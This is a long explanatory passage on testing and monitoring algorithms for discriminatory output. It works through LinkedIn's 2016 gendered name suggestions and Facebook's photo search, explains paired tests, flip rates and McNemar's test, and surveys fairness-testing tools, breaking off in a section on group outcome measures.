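# Testing and monitoring algorithms for discriminatory output: what the tests catch and what they miss

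## What discriminatory output is: LinkedIn's name suggestions

Organisations use algorithms to rank job applicants, order search results, crop photographs, pick out welfare claims for investigation and write text. *Discriminatory output* treats or depicts one group of people worse than another, where the groups differ in a *protected attribute*, a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. An organisation can look for such output by running test cases before release and by measuring what the system produces once people use it. People choose which cases to try and what to count, so both checks can miss a disparity that nobody thought to look for.

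A minor 2016 episode at LinkedIn, the professional networking site, introduces most of the ideas here. It involved the "did you mean" line that a search engine displays when a query looks like a misspelling.

A LinkedIn search for "Stephanie Williams" brought up a prompt asking whether the searcher meant "Stephen Williams", even though about 2,500 profiles matched Stephanie Williams. Day (2016), in *How LinkedIn's search engine may reflect a gender bias*, an article for The Seattle Times, reported similar prompts for other popular female first names paired with placeholder surnames. LinkedIn suggested "Andrew Jones" for "Andrea Jones", Daniel for Danielle, Michael for Michaela and Alex for Alexa. At least a dozen of the most common female names in the US drew a male suggestion, while searches for the 100 most common male names drew no female suggestions. Quartz's *LinkedIn's search algorithm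 apparently favored men until this week* reports that a search for "Stephen Williams" simply displayed 7,200 results.

LinkedIn denied any bias. Its spokeswoman, Suzi Owens, told Day that the suggestions were generated automatically from past searches, and that the company did not ask members their gender at registration or try to guess it. In the BBC's *LinkedIn denies gender bias claim over site search*, the company attributed the prompts to "relative frequencies of words appearing in past queries and member profiles". On 7 September, about a week after Day's article, LinkedIn changed the feature so that it recognised people's names and stopped suggesting male or female alternatives. Quartz then searched for Dana, Joan, Danielle, Alexa and Stephanie and got no prompts.

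Even if everything Owens said is true, the prompts could still affect only one sex because of how such a feature learns.

### How a search engine learns what people meant

A word processor's spell checker compares each word with a dictionary. That works badly for search, because queries are full of names, brands and new words. *Spelling correction as an iterative process that exploits the collective knowledge* (Cucerzan and Brill, 2004) describes an alternative from Microsoft that uses the log of past queries as the main guide to what people write. In that log, "albert einstein" appeared 4,834 times, "albert einstien" 525 times and "albert einstine" 149 times. Correct spellings tend to outnumber errors, and small errors tend to outnumber large ones, so a program can often find the right spelling by comparing counts.

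The method needs a measure of closeness as well as a count. The usual measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Andrea is one change from Andrew, Danielle two from Daniel, Stephanie three from Stephen. The program collects the strings within some distance of what the user typed and proposes the most probable one. If *w* is the typed query and *v* a candidate, Bayes' rule gives

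P(*v* | *w*) ∝ P(*v*) × P(*w* | *v*)

Here P(*v*) is how often people search for *v*, and P(*w* | *v*) is the chance that somebody who wants *v* types *w*.

Cucerzan and Brill wanted their system to change valid words too, since a searcher who types "golf war" probably wants "gulf war". But this also produced silly corrections. When allowed two letter changes, the system turned "log wood" into "dog food", so they had to stop it from changing two neighbouring valid words at once. That rule would not prevent the suggestion for "Stephanie Williams", where only one word changes.

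Query logs also record what people type next, which can reveal spelling corrections. Twitter's *Related queries and spelling corrections in search* gives the example of a user who types "justin beiber" and then, in the same session, "justin bieber". The service treats the later query as a possible correction of the earlier one. *Learning Alternative Name Spellings* (2014) gathers pairs of names in the same way, on the assumption that users frequently search for variations of the same name. That assumption can fail in a directory of professionals. Somebody may look up Stephanie Williams and then, for an unrelated reason, Stephen Williams, and the log looks the same as if the searcher had corrected a mistake.

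LinkedIn did not publish the algorithm behind its 2016 prompts. *Deep Natural Language Processing for LinkedIn Search* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is the nearest detailed account, but it covers a related feature, "People also search for". The older version of that feature paired queries that a user typed within ten minutes of each other if the queries shared a word, as "Stephanie Williams" and "Stephen Williams" do, or if several users had typed both. It ranked the pairs by how often they occurred. The feature's data contained no people's names by 2021, so the paper describes the general technique but does not explain the 2016 prompts.

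### A rule with no gender in it

A hypothetical rule can reproduce the main example. The program suggests the nearest spelling within three letter changes that is at least twice as common as the query, measured by number of profiles. Stephen Williams has 7,200 profiles and Stephanie Williams has 2,500, a ratio of 2.88, so a search for Stephanie triggers the prompt. A search for Stephen doesn't, because the reverse ratio is 0.35. Two names can't each be twice as common as the other, so the rule never suggests them in both directions. It contains no gender variable and applies identically to every query.

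Counting popularity alone is also a poor way to correct names, regardless of its effect on women, because it leaves out the chance of a typing mistake, which Bayes' formula requires. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand searchers who want Stephen Williams types "Stephanie" by mistake. Then about three in every thousand searches for Stephanie Williams come from people who wanted Stephen, and the prompt is wrong the other 997 times.

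Google had the same problem two years earlier. *Why did this simple Google Search get retweeted 3,500 times?* (TED, 2014) describes a search for an "english major who taught herself calculus", for which Google suggested "himself". The company explained that "taught himself calculus" appeared about 282,000 times on the web, partly because of a popular story about Einstein, while "taught herself calculus" appeared only about 4,000 times. A search engine may suggest a phrase that is much more common than a similar one the user typed. So by 2016 one-way gendered prompts were a known failure of search engines, and a tester could have thought to look for them.

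It is less clear whether frequency explains the whole LinkedIn pattern. Under the rule, each pair of names can produce a prompt in only one direction, but that direction need not be the same for every pair. As a rough check, the table applies the made-up rule to six names from the Social Security Administration's *Top Names Over the Last 100 Years*, which counts US births from 1925 to 2024.

| Name searched | Near spelling | Births, name searched | Births, near spelling | Ratio | Prompt under the rule | Prompt on LinkedIn |
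|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danielle | Daniel | 371,135 | 1,913,775 | 5.2 | yes | yes |
| Andrea | Andrew | 442,601 | 1,259,356 | 2.8 | yes | yes |
| Stephanie | Stephen | 740,151 | 836,135 | 1.1 | no | yes |
| Gary | Mary | 900,286 | 2,913,902 | 3.2 | yes | none reported |
| Mark | Mary | 1,350,570 | 2,913,902 | 2.2 | yes | none reported |
| Carl | Carol | 397,874 | 799,326 | 2.0 | yes | none reported |

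The figures give LinkedIn's explanation some support. The most common male names have more births than the most common female names. Christopher, the tenth male name, has 2,059,450, while Sarah, the tenth female name, has 983,348. A frequency rule will therefore tend to suggest men's names for women's names, but it should sometimes do the reverse. Gary, Mark and Carl are all among the 100 most common male names in these records. If they were also on the list behind Day's article, the rule would have produced at least three female suggestions, whereas LinkedIn produced none. Changing the threshold does not resolve this discrepancy, because Gary has a higher ratio than Andrea.

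Births are a crude stand-in for LinkedIn's data, of course. Many of the Marys in the table had died or retired by 2016. In the Social Security Administration's *Top names of the 1960s*, Mark outnumbers Mary by 441,381 to 355,238, so among middle-aged professionals that prompt might well disappear. Stephanie is a warning in the other direction, since births put Stephen barely ahead while LinkedIn's own results put him far ahead. (Adding the Stevens brings the birth ratio to 2.87, almost exactly LinkedIn's figure. *Fast, lenient and accurate*, a paper on LinkedIn's instant search, mentions clusters of names for handling misspellings, so perhaps the 7,200 included Stevens. It may also be coincidence.)

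Other design details could also affect the result. Several of the female names in Day's examples, such as Michaela and Alexa, are male names with an added ending, so a program that penalises dropping a letter less than adding one would favour the male names. A program that heavily penalises changing the first letter would never suggest Mary to someone searching for Gary. Searchers may also have looked up men more often. Membership figures give little reason to expect that, at least in the US, where a Pew survey that Day cites found 26 percent of male internet users and 25 percent of female ones on LinkedIn, but those figures don't measure how often people search for men or women. Chance is the least likely explanation. If each of a dozen prompts had been equally likely to run in either direction, all twelve would run from female to male about once in 4,096 tries.

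Frequency can therefore produce one-way prompts without any gender variable, and it probably explains much of what Day reported. It does not obviously explain the result of zero in a hundred, and nobody outside LinkedIn can identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

### Implausible results and discriminatory results

The prompt for Stephanie Williams was implausible because a name with 2,500 exact matches is unlikely to be a misspelling. It was also part of a pattern that affected women's names. Either fault can occur without the other. If LinkedIn had suggested "Steven" to people who typed "Stephen", the suggestion would have been just as implausible but unrelated to sex. Someone who types "Stephani Wiliams" has clearly made a mistake and may welcome a correction. If the system always corrected that mistake to "Stephen", each suggestion would look reasonable on its own, but the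 pattern across many searches would look discriminatory.

The two faults need separate checks. To catch implausible suggestions, the tester counts the exact matches for the original query each time the site suggests another name, and flags the suggestion if there are more than, say, a hundred. This check requires no information about anyone's sex. To catch the discriminatory pattern, the tester searches for 100 common female names and 100 common male ones, all with the same surname, and counts the suggestions that switch from one sex to the other. This is a simple *paired test*, which compares inputs that differ only in a protected attribute or a proxy for it. The first check would have flagged the suggestion for Stephanie Williams immediately. The second would have found, after 200 searches, a dozen or more switches in one direction and none in the other.

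Cucerzan and Brill tested their spelling-correction system on 864 queries that two human judges both considered valid, and it suggested an alternative for 131 of them, or 15 percent. They accepted this because they cared more about catching real errors, and because users can easily ignore a needless suggestion, such as "cowboy ropes" for someone who wants cowboy robes. That reasoning is sensible for a single query, but it treats every needless suggestion as equally minor and doesn't address whether the suggestions repeatedly affect the same people.

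Their experiment also indicates why LinkedIn's fix was natural. When they removed the system's list of trusted English words, needless suggestions on valid queries rose from 15 to 28 percent. LinkedIn did the reverse by enabling its feature to recognise names. According to Quartz, the change covered popular names, and the five that Quartz tried afterwards were all fairly common. A member with a rare name, perhaps one from a small immigrant community, may not have benefited.

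A *pretest* checks a system's output before the system affects anyone, and the 200 searches could have served as one. But a feature that learns from its users can pass a pretest and drift afterwards. Twitter first rebuilt its suggestions periodically, found that they lagged several hours behind new trends, and rewrote the service to update continuously. In the first two weeks after launch, the new service corrected 5 million queries and offered suggestions on 100 million more. A pretest could not have covered what such a system learned after launch. *Monitoring*, the repeated measurement of output while a system is in use, can detect such drift. LinkedIn, for example, might have counted each week how often it suggested a male name in place of a female one, and how often it did the reverse.

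An *audit* is a documented test against a stated standard, done by the organisation itself or by an outsider. An example of a standard could be "No suggestion may replace a name that has more than a hundred exact matches." The Seattle Times searches were close to an outside audit, but the newspaper had no written standard to apply. Reporters find many problems of this sort.

### Facebook's search for photos of friends

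In February 2019 the Belgian security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire noticed another asymmetry, in Facebook's search. Hughes (2019), in *Facebook lets you search for pictures of your female friends*, repeated the search on several accounts and found that "photos of my female friends" returned pictures of the user's female friends. "Photos of my male friends" returned pictures from accounts and groups the user did not follow, along with a suggestion that the user had meant to type "female". Matsakis (2019), in *Why Facebook Search Suggests 'Photos of Female Friends in Bikinis'*, reports that the male search gave no results, so the details may have varied between accounts or days.

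Facebook first told reporters that this was a bug. Cuthbertson (2019), in *Facebook's 'sexist' search function suggests photos of female friends in bikinis*, writes that the company later changed its explanation, saying that the search bar's suggestions are based on popular and recent searches. By that account, enough people had searched for photos of female friends in bikinis for the phrase to appear as a suggestion. Jennifer Grygiel, a communications scholar at Syracuse University, called the suggestions "abusive".

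Facebook's prompt was as implausible as LinkedIn's, since "male" was spelled correctly and the query made sense. But LinkedIn's prompts steered searchers away from women on a site where people want to be found, while Facebook's steered them towards women who had not asked for strangers or acquaintances to look through their photos. A tester who counted only how often each sex appears in results would score Facebook's search as favourable to women. The count shows that the output is uneven, but somebody still has to judge whether appearing more often or less often is worse.

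### Unequal treatment, unequal impact and two kinds of harm

Both companies say that the system follows what users do and that nobody told it to favour men or to single out women. This addresses only *unequal treatment*, which means handling people differently because of a protected attribute. Discrimination can also take the form of *unequal impact*, which means applying the same rule to everyone with results that leave one group worse off. If LinkedIn's account is right, its prompts involved no unequal treatment, and the made-up rule above shows that this is quite possible. But the dozen names against none are evidence of unequal impact, and the absence of a gender variable does not rebut that evidence.

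The rule is linked to women's names through a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute without stating it. A first name is a very good proxy for sex. Other proxies, such as wording, are harder to spot. In late 2025 some women on LinkedIn suspected that its feed showed their posts to fewer people than men's. The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* (2025) describes one of them, Megan Cornish, who used ChatGPT to rewrite her profile in more "male-coded" language. The rewrite removed words such as "communicator", and her impressions quadrupled within a week. Davis's *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* (2025) describes a woman who changed her account's gender to male and her name to Michael. The gender setting is the protected attribute itself, while the name and the wording are proxies. One person's week of posts is weak evidence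 that any of these affects reach, because reach can change for many other reasons.

Leaving gender out of a system also has a drawback, because a company that does not know its members' gender cannot directly compare how men and women fare. LinkedIn seems to have changed its approach. Fortune (2020) reported that by 2020 members could choose to give their race, gender and ethnicity, that the company did not infer them by any other method, and that staff discussed whether a change to the site would help some users at the expense of others. A list of common names was enough to find the 2016 prompts, even without data on members' gender.

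The harm can also take different forms. *Harm by allocation* deprives people of an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or a place in search results. *Harm by representation* depicts a group in a demeaning way, whether or not anyone loses anything tangible. Noble (2018), in *Algorithms of Oppression*, describes a campaign, featured on the United Nations website, that printed Google's sexist search suggestions over the mouths of women of colour. The suggestions reflected popular searches, and the complaint was about what they conveyed about women. The AI Incident Database's entry on the LinkedIn case, *Incident 47*, likewise records an unintentional, intangible harm to women. LinkedIn's prompts raise the question of representation because they marked a woman's name as a probable mistake for a man's. They may also have done harm by allocation, if recruiters followed them and never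 saw the women they were looking for. No published figures show how often that happened.

### Were the prompts discrimination?

Those who call the suggestions discriminatory can point to the consistency of the pattern, which followed sex across a dozen names, and to the setting, a site where being found can lead to work. They can add that the prompts helped almost nobody. Many disputes over algorithms involve weighing an accurate prediction against an unequal result, but LinkedIn's suggestions were usually wrong as well as unequal, and the company removed them within about a week with no reported loss. The fact that the system learned from its users does little to excuse the result. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher whom Day quotes, wrote that "histories of discrimination can live on in digital platforms", and a rule that bases its suggestions on past popularity can easily prolong them.

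There is also a reasonable case that the suggestions were not discriminatory. All 2,500 profiles still appeared beneath the prompt, which a searcher could ignore. LinkedIn applied the same rule to every query, and part of the asymmetry may exist because American parents chose common names more often for boys than for girls. The rule would also have inconvenienced men with uncommon names, but a test of the 100 most common male names leaves them out. Most importantly, nobody has shown that any woman lost a contact or a job as a result. If every statistical difference between the sexes counts as discrimination, however trivial its effect, the word becomes too weak to describe serious cases in hiring and lending.

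That last objection is a good reason to treat the LinkedIn prompts as much less serious than a biased hiring system, but they are still discriminatory output under the definition used here. A site that repeatedly suggests a man's name when someone has correctly typed a woman's depicts women worse than men, whether or not anyone intended it. Whether the prompts also reduced women's opportunities is an open question. LinkedIn could have investigated it by using its own logs to count how many searchers clicked on "Stephen" and never went back to "Stephanie".

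## Paired tests that change only the name or group

Searching LinkedIn for a hundred women's names and a hundred men's names is a loose sort of paired test, because Stephanie and Stephen differ in popularity as well as in sex. A stricter version takes one complete input, such as a résumé, changes a protected attribute or a proxy for it, and leaves everything else alone. Let *f* be the system, *x* the part of the input that stays fixed, and *a* and *a′* two values of the attribute. The result *flips* if

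*f*(*x*, *a*) ≠ *f*(*x*, *a′*)

and the *flip rate* is the share of inputs for which this happens. If the system produces a score instead of a yes or no, the tester chooses a tolerance and counts a flip when the two scores differ by more than that.

The tester doesn't need to know the right decision, because changing the name on a résumé shouldn't change the outcome, whether or not the applicant deserves an interview. An organisation can therefore run the test before it has any record of how its decisions turned out.

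### From employers to software

Social scientists developed the method to study human employers. Early American versions sent trained pairs of people, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same jobs in person. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan list three weaknesses of this approach. Two people never match in everything an employer might notice, testers know the study's purpose and may behave accordingly, and the cost keeps the number of pairs so small that one badly matched pair can strongly affect the result. Written applications avoid most of these problems, and researchers in the United Kingdom had used them since about 1970.

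In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. They answered most ads with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate as much as about eight more years of experience did.

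Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, sending more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They planned to send four pairs of applications to each job, with one Black and one white name in each pair. Employers contacted about 25 percent of the applicants with white names and 23 percent of those with Black names. The most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. For sex, the average gap was close to zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gaps varied little with the outside vendor that ran a company's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening software explains the differences between companies.

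In these experiments, researchers cannot send an employer the same résumé under two names, because the employer would notice. The résumés in a pair have to differ in other details, and randomly assigning the names evens out those differences only on average. If an employer calls Greg and ignores Jamal, the reason may be the name or another difference between the résumés. A field experiment can therefore measure the average effect of a name quite well without showing which applicants lost out because of it.

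Software removes this obstacle. The tester can submit the same résumé twice with only the name changed, and if the program always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference in the result must come from the name. Some systems, including most language models as people normally use them, can give different answers to the same input. For those, the tester should also run identical inputs repeatedly to measure how often the result changes.

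### Counting the flips

Suppose a tester puts 1,000 résumés through a screening program, each once with a Black name and once with a white name. The program accepts 200 under both names and rejects 710 under both. It accepts another 60 only under the white name and 30 only under the Black name. The selection rates are 26 percent for white names and 23 percent for Black names, a net gap of three points.

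*McNemar's test* checks whether such a gap could easily be chance. It uses only the 90 flips, because a pair with the same result under both names contains no information about which name does better. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of flips in each direction, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

The further the statistic is from zero, the harder it is to attribute the imbalance to chance. The *p-value* is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 if each flip were equally likely to go either way, like getting 60 or more heads or 60 or more tails in 90 tosses of a fair coin. Here it is about 0.002. Researchers commonly treat anything below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

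The p-value is not the probability that the program is fair, and it doesn't measure how much harm the program does. With enough pairs, even a trivial gap produces a tiny p-value. With only 100 pairs, six flips in one direction and three in the other would give a p-value of about 0.5, although the gap would still be three percentage points.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes ordinary differences between applicants from the comparison. If the tester had compared 1,000 white applicants with 1,000 different Black applicants and found the same rates of 26 and 23 percent, the usual test for two separate groups would give a p-value of about 0.12.

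In the 1,323 newspaper ads, employers favoured the applicants with white names in 111 cases, those with Black names in 46, and neither in 1,166, mostly because nobody got a call. A similar calculation gives a McNemar's statistic of about 27 and a p-value below one in a million. The 46 cases are not proof that 46 employers preferred Black applicants, because the résumés also differed in other ways.

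### No gap between groups, but unequal treatment

The net gap and the flip rate measure different things, as the table shows for three hypothetical programs, each tested on 1,000 pairs.

| Program | Flips against Black names | Flips against white names | Flip rate | Net gap | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 9% | 3 points | 10 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 3% | 3 points | 30 |

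Program B selects the same share of each group, and McNemar's test detects no difference, yet 9 percent of applicants would have received a different answer under the other name. Program C has the same gap in selection rates as A, but changing the name changes the answer for only a third as many people. Selection rates alone cannot distinguish A from C, or B from a program that ignores names.

A real algorithm can produce similar overall results for men and women and still change many individual results when only the gender changes. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) examined a decision tree that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The tree followed a published method for avoiding gender discrimination, and its results for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points on artificial people generated for the test. Changing only the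 gender flipped 11.27 percent of the results. Together, these figures imply that nearly 6 percent flipped in one direction and a little over 5 percent in the other.

In principle, the net gap cannot exceed the flip rate, because *b* − *c* cannot be larger than *b* + *c*. Several of Galhotra and colleagues' published scores break this rule by up to 1.7 points, which gives a rough idea of the sampling error. The decision tree's 11 percent is far too large for sampling error to explain.

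People can disagree about how much balanced flips matter. No group loses overall, and the people affected may be borderline cases whose results any small change would flip. But each of those 90 applicants got a decision that depended on a name, and a woman rejected for being a woman isn't helped by the program also rejecting a man for being a man. A tester can learn more by also swapping names within a group. If replacing Emily with Anne flips 9 percent of results too, the program reacts erratically to names in general, which is a fault and probably a reason not to use it, but isn't evidence about race. If that swap almost never changes the result, the 9 percent found between groups is much more troubling.

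### How automated tools look for flips

A tester who has real résumés can change the names on them. Automated tools also generate inputs to cover combinations that those résumés lack.

Themis, the tool that Galhotra and colleagues built, needs only a working copy of the program and a description of what a valid input looks like. It fills in every field at random, runs the program, tries the other values of the protected attribute, and records whether any of them changes the result. It keeps going until the margin of error is small enough:

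*z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *r*) < *ε*

Here *p* is the flip rate so far, *r* is the number of inputs tried, *ε* is the margin of error the tester will accept, and *z* is a constant that depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95 percent). At a flip rate of 9 percent, a margin of two percentage points requires about 790 inputs, and a margin of one point requires about 3,150.

The stopping rule works poorly when flips are rare. If the first batch contains none, *p* is zero, so the formula gives an error of zero and Themis stops. Themis requires a minimum number of inputs, but if one input in 1,000 flips and the minimum is 100, it would miss the problem about nine times in ten.

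Flips tend to cluster, and later tools exploit this. For example, a loan program might approve anyone with 50 points and give men two extra. The decision will flip only for applicants who score at least 48 but less than 50 without the bonus. Random inputs seldom fall in that narrow band, but once the tool finds one that does, an applicant with a slightly higher income probably falls in it too. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced Aequitas, a tool built on this idea. Aequitas first samples inputs at random. When it finds a flip, it moves one of the unprotected features a step up or down and tests again, gradually favouring the features and directions that keep producing flips.

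Across six programs, up to 70 percent of the inputs that Aequitas generated flipped. That figure measures how efficiently the search finds flips, not the share of real applicants whom a program treats differently. Udeshi and colleagues use purely random samples to estimate how common flips are among all possible inputs. That estimate isn't the rate among actual applicants either, because they are not a random draw from every combination of features.

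Researchers have since refined both stages. *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (2023), an overview, lists tools that replace the random first stage with a systematic spread of combinations, and others that learn by trial and error which inputs to generate. For neural networks, a tool can use the *gradient*, which measures how much the output would change in response to a small change in each feature. Following the gradient leads towards the boundary between yes and no, where switching the group is most likely to change the result. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) describes such a tool, ADF, and explains that Aequitas uses one pattern of changes for all inputs while ADF works out a separate direction for each. Gradients require access to the network's internals, which a company testing a vendor's product may not have. The method in *Latent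 Imitator* (2023) approximates the boundary without that access, and is also designed to keep the generated people realistic.

None of these searches can prove that a program's decision never flips. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) contrasts them with *verification*, which tries to prove mathematically that changing the attribute never changes the decision for a whole class of people. When verification succeeds, it gives a stronger guarantee, but it requires far more computation and an exact description of the model.

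### Recent tools and the people who might use them

A single pair can reveal at most two different results. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) examine how widely one person's results can vary across every combination of protected attributes. Their tool, HyFair, starts with a solver, a program that analyzes the network's equations and either proves that no pair's scores differ by more than a set tolerance or finds a pair whose scores do. If it finds one, HyFair searches at random around that example for the person whose scores fall into the largest number of distinct clusters.

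In one income model with 90 combinations of protected attributes, the scores for a single set of qualifications fell into as many as 19 distinct clusters. On average, only about four of 2,245 discriminatory inputs were that extreme. An ordinary paired test would count all 2,245 equally, whereas the number of clusters helps a developer decide which to investigate first. It also reveals arbitrariness that a comparison of two groups would miss, since 19 different scores for the same qualifications can hardly all be right.

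*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Remi, a tool that finds where flips occur. It labels each pair by whether the result flipped, then learns simple rules that describe the flips, such as an age of 20 or less combined with three or fewer prior offences. An organisation can use the rules as guardrails and send anyone who fits one to a human reviewer. On neural networks, this cut discriminatory decisions by 40 to 70 percent. The guardrails don't repair the model, so the outcome for anyone flagged depends on the reviewer.

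Little evidence suggests that many practitioners use tools of this kind. In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people working on four AI projects at a large South American software company. The interviewees mostly improvised their testing and complained of deadlines, unrepresentative data and a lack of suitable tools. One team did something close to a paired test by altering the shirts, positions and hands of people in images. Another interviewee said that pressure for quick results had kept the team from investigating possible bias in depth.

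One company is weak evidence, but other studies suggest the same. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, studied 204 public software projects that already used a library for measuring or reducing bias. Even these developers measured gaps between groups more often than the treatment of individuals, and many struggled to define fairness for their own project. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reviewed 95 research papers and found little collaboration with industry and few methods that were nearly ready for industry use. Changing the names on a few hundred résumés takes no special tool, so companies may run paired tests that they never publish.

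### What else a name reveals

Many paired tests use a name to stand for race, but a name can also suggest class, age or region. If employers or programs respond to one of those, the tester may wrongly attribute the difference to race.

Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were much more common in one group than the other among babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not recognise them as Black names, even though they were much more common among Black babies in the birth records. Software testers face a further uncertainty, because a survey of people does not show what a program has learned to associate with a name.

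The experiment's names also differed in class, with Black names of below-average status for Black girls and white names of above-average status for white girls. Among Massachusetts girls with the Black names, 61 percent had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 70 percent of all Black girls. For the white names, the figure was 92 percent, compared with 84 percent of all white girls.

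However, names with better-educated mothers tended to receive fewer callbacks in all four combinations of race and sex, although the relationship was never strong enough to rule out chance. Among the Black women's names, Aisha had the best-educated mothers (77 percent) and the fewest callbacks (2.2 percent), while Latonya had the least-educated (31 percent) and received 9.1 percent. This counts against class as the main explanation for the gap, since class would predict more callbacks for names with better-educated mothers. But with nine names in each combination, and only about 70 résumés sent under each man's name, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

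The obvious remedy is to use more names. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, and combined them with surnames to make about 500 full names for each. Within each combination, employers' responses to individual first names differed no more than chance could explain, which is better evidence that the names mainly conveyed race and sex. Using more names also matters statistically, because a thousand pairs that all replace Emily with Lakisha test those two names very precisely but provide almost no evidence about others. McNemar's test will not reveal this problem because it treats the pairs as independent.

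All the names on a long list can still share a bias. Kline and colleagues also picked names that were common among people born between 1974 and 1979, who are in their late forties or early fifties in 2026. Such a name might look slightly odd on a recent graduate's résumé. This doesn't matter if the names for both groups are equally dated, but pairing an old-fashioned name with a modern one tests for age as well. Names from Massachusetts birth certificates may also carry different associations in Texas, let alone in another country.

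If a program marks down Lakisha because her name is associated with poverty, she still loses the interview, and so do other women with that name. The link to class does not excuse the program, but it affects what else the tester should look for. A program that penalises names associated with poverty will also harm white applicants who have such names, and a test whose only white names are Emily and Greg will miss this harm.

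### When other features reveal the group

A paired test can also miss discrimination because the name is only one of many clues to a person's group. Udeshi and colleagues give the example of a city where some ethnic groups live in particular areas, so a lender's program can infer ethnicity from an address without receiving it as an input. If the tester changes the name on the application but not the address, the program may make the same decision. The test then shows no change, even though the program is penalising the group by penalising the neighbourhood.

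The 2026 paper on Remi describes an extreme case, a simulated hiring program that considers only years of experience and the rank of an applicant's college, where a lower number is better. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5. Ethnicity is not an input, so changing it alone never changes a decision. In the simulated population, however, belonging to one ethnic group adds five to the college rank. An applicant with 13 years of experience from a college ranked 16th scores −3 and is hired. The applicant's counterpart in the other group attends a college ranked 21st, scores −8 and is rejected.

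When Akash and colleagues changed ethnicity and adjusted the college rank to match, 2,250 of 30,000 decisions flipped. The program's flip rate is therefore zero or 7.5 percent, depending on whether the tester also adjusts college rank.

That adjustment was easy because the simulation specifies exactly how ethnicity affects college. Nobody knows this for real applicants, so the tester has to guess. People also disagree on principle about whether to adjust college at all. Some will say that two applicants from different colleges are not alike in the relevant sense, and that an employer may reasonably prefer one of them. Others will reply that if one group has had less access to highly ranked colleges, holding college fixed removes the disadvantage the test should detect. A paired test cannot settle this, but the tester can report both flip rates and state which features changed.

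### People who could not exist

Some swaps produce nonsense. The census data that researchers often use for these tests includes a person's role in the household, so changing "male" to "female" can create a female husband, which the original data doesn't contain. Remi avoids this by also changing "husband" to "wife". Other inconsistencies are harder to repair automatically because features such as age and education vary together. A program's answer for a 19-year-old with a doctorate and 30 years of experience may flip only because its training data included no similar cases, and a developer could waste a lot of time on it. Several of the practitioners' complaints about time would apply here, and de Souza Santos and colleagues mention false alarms from unrealistic tests as a known difficulty.

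The tester can avoid many of these by starting from real applications and changing as little as possible. Galhotra and colleagues warn that this may hide discrimination, since last year's applicants do not include everyone who might apply next year. Real applications give a better estimate of how many people a program treats differently now. Generated applications are better for finding faults that have not yet affected anyone, provided somebody looks at the examples before drawing conclusions.

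### Attributes that nobody varies

The last weakness, which better search does not fix, is that a paired test covers only the attributes the tester decides to change. Galhotra and colleagues examined a decision tree meant to avoid gender discrimination, built with a method that did not constrain race. The tree would have passed a check of the gap between men and women. When the researchers changed race instead, 38.4 percent of the results flipped, almost all against the same group, leaving a net gap of about 37 points.

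Random assignment makes it fairly easy to vary several attributes in one experiment. Kline and colleagues varied age, pronouns and membership of LGBTQ clubs along with race and sex, and found a small penalty for applicants over 40. But each added attribute multiplies the combinations to test, and the data may not include the attribute. Eight of the twenty systems in the Themis study used a German credit dataset with no information on race, so the published table of flip rates leaves race blank for them.

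## Comparing outcomes between groups, and why the measures disagree

A lending program that penalises certain neighbourhoods can pass a paired test that changes only the applicant's name. Comparing the share of applicants from each ethnic group who get a loan is more likely to reveal the penalty, because it includes the effect of address, college and anything else that varies with ethnicity. But the groups may also differ in ways that legitimately matter to the decision. Testers have several measures that allow for this differently, and the same program can look fair on one and unfair on another.

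### Measures from one table

Suppose a tax office uses a program to pick returns for investigation. The office tests the program on 2,000 old returns, 1,000 from each of two groups. Inspectors already know which of these returns understated income. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Understated income, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Understated income, not flagged | 100 | 40 |
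| Honest, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Honest, not flagged | 400 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the property the program is meant to detect. Here it is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B.

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable result. Here that result is being left alone, and the rate is 50 percent for group A and 80 percent for group B. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so group A's is 50/80, or 0.625. Both measures describe how a benefit or burden falls on each group as a whole, regardless of what its members did.

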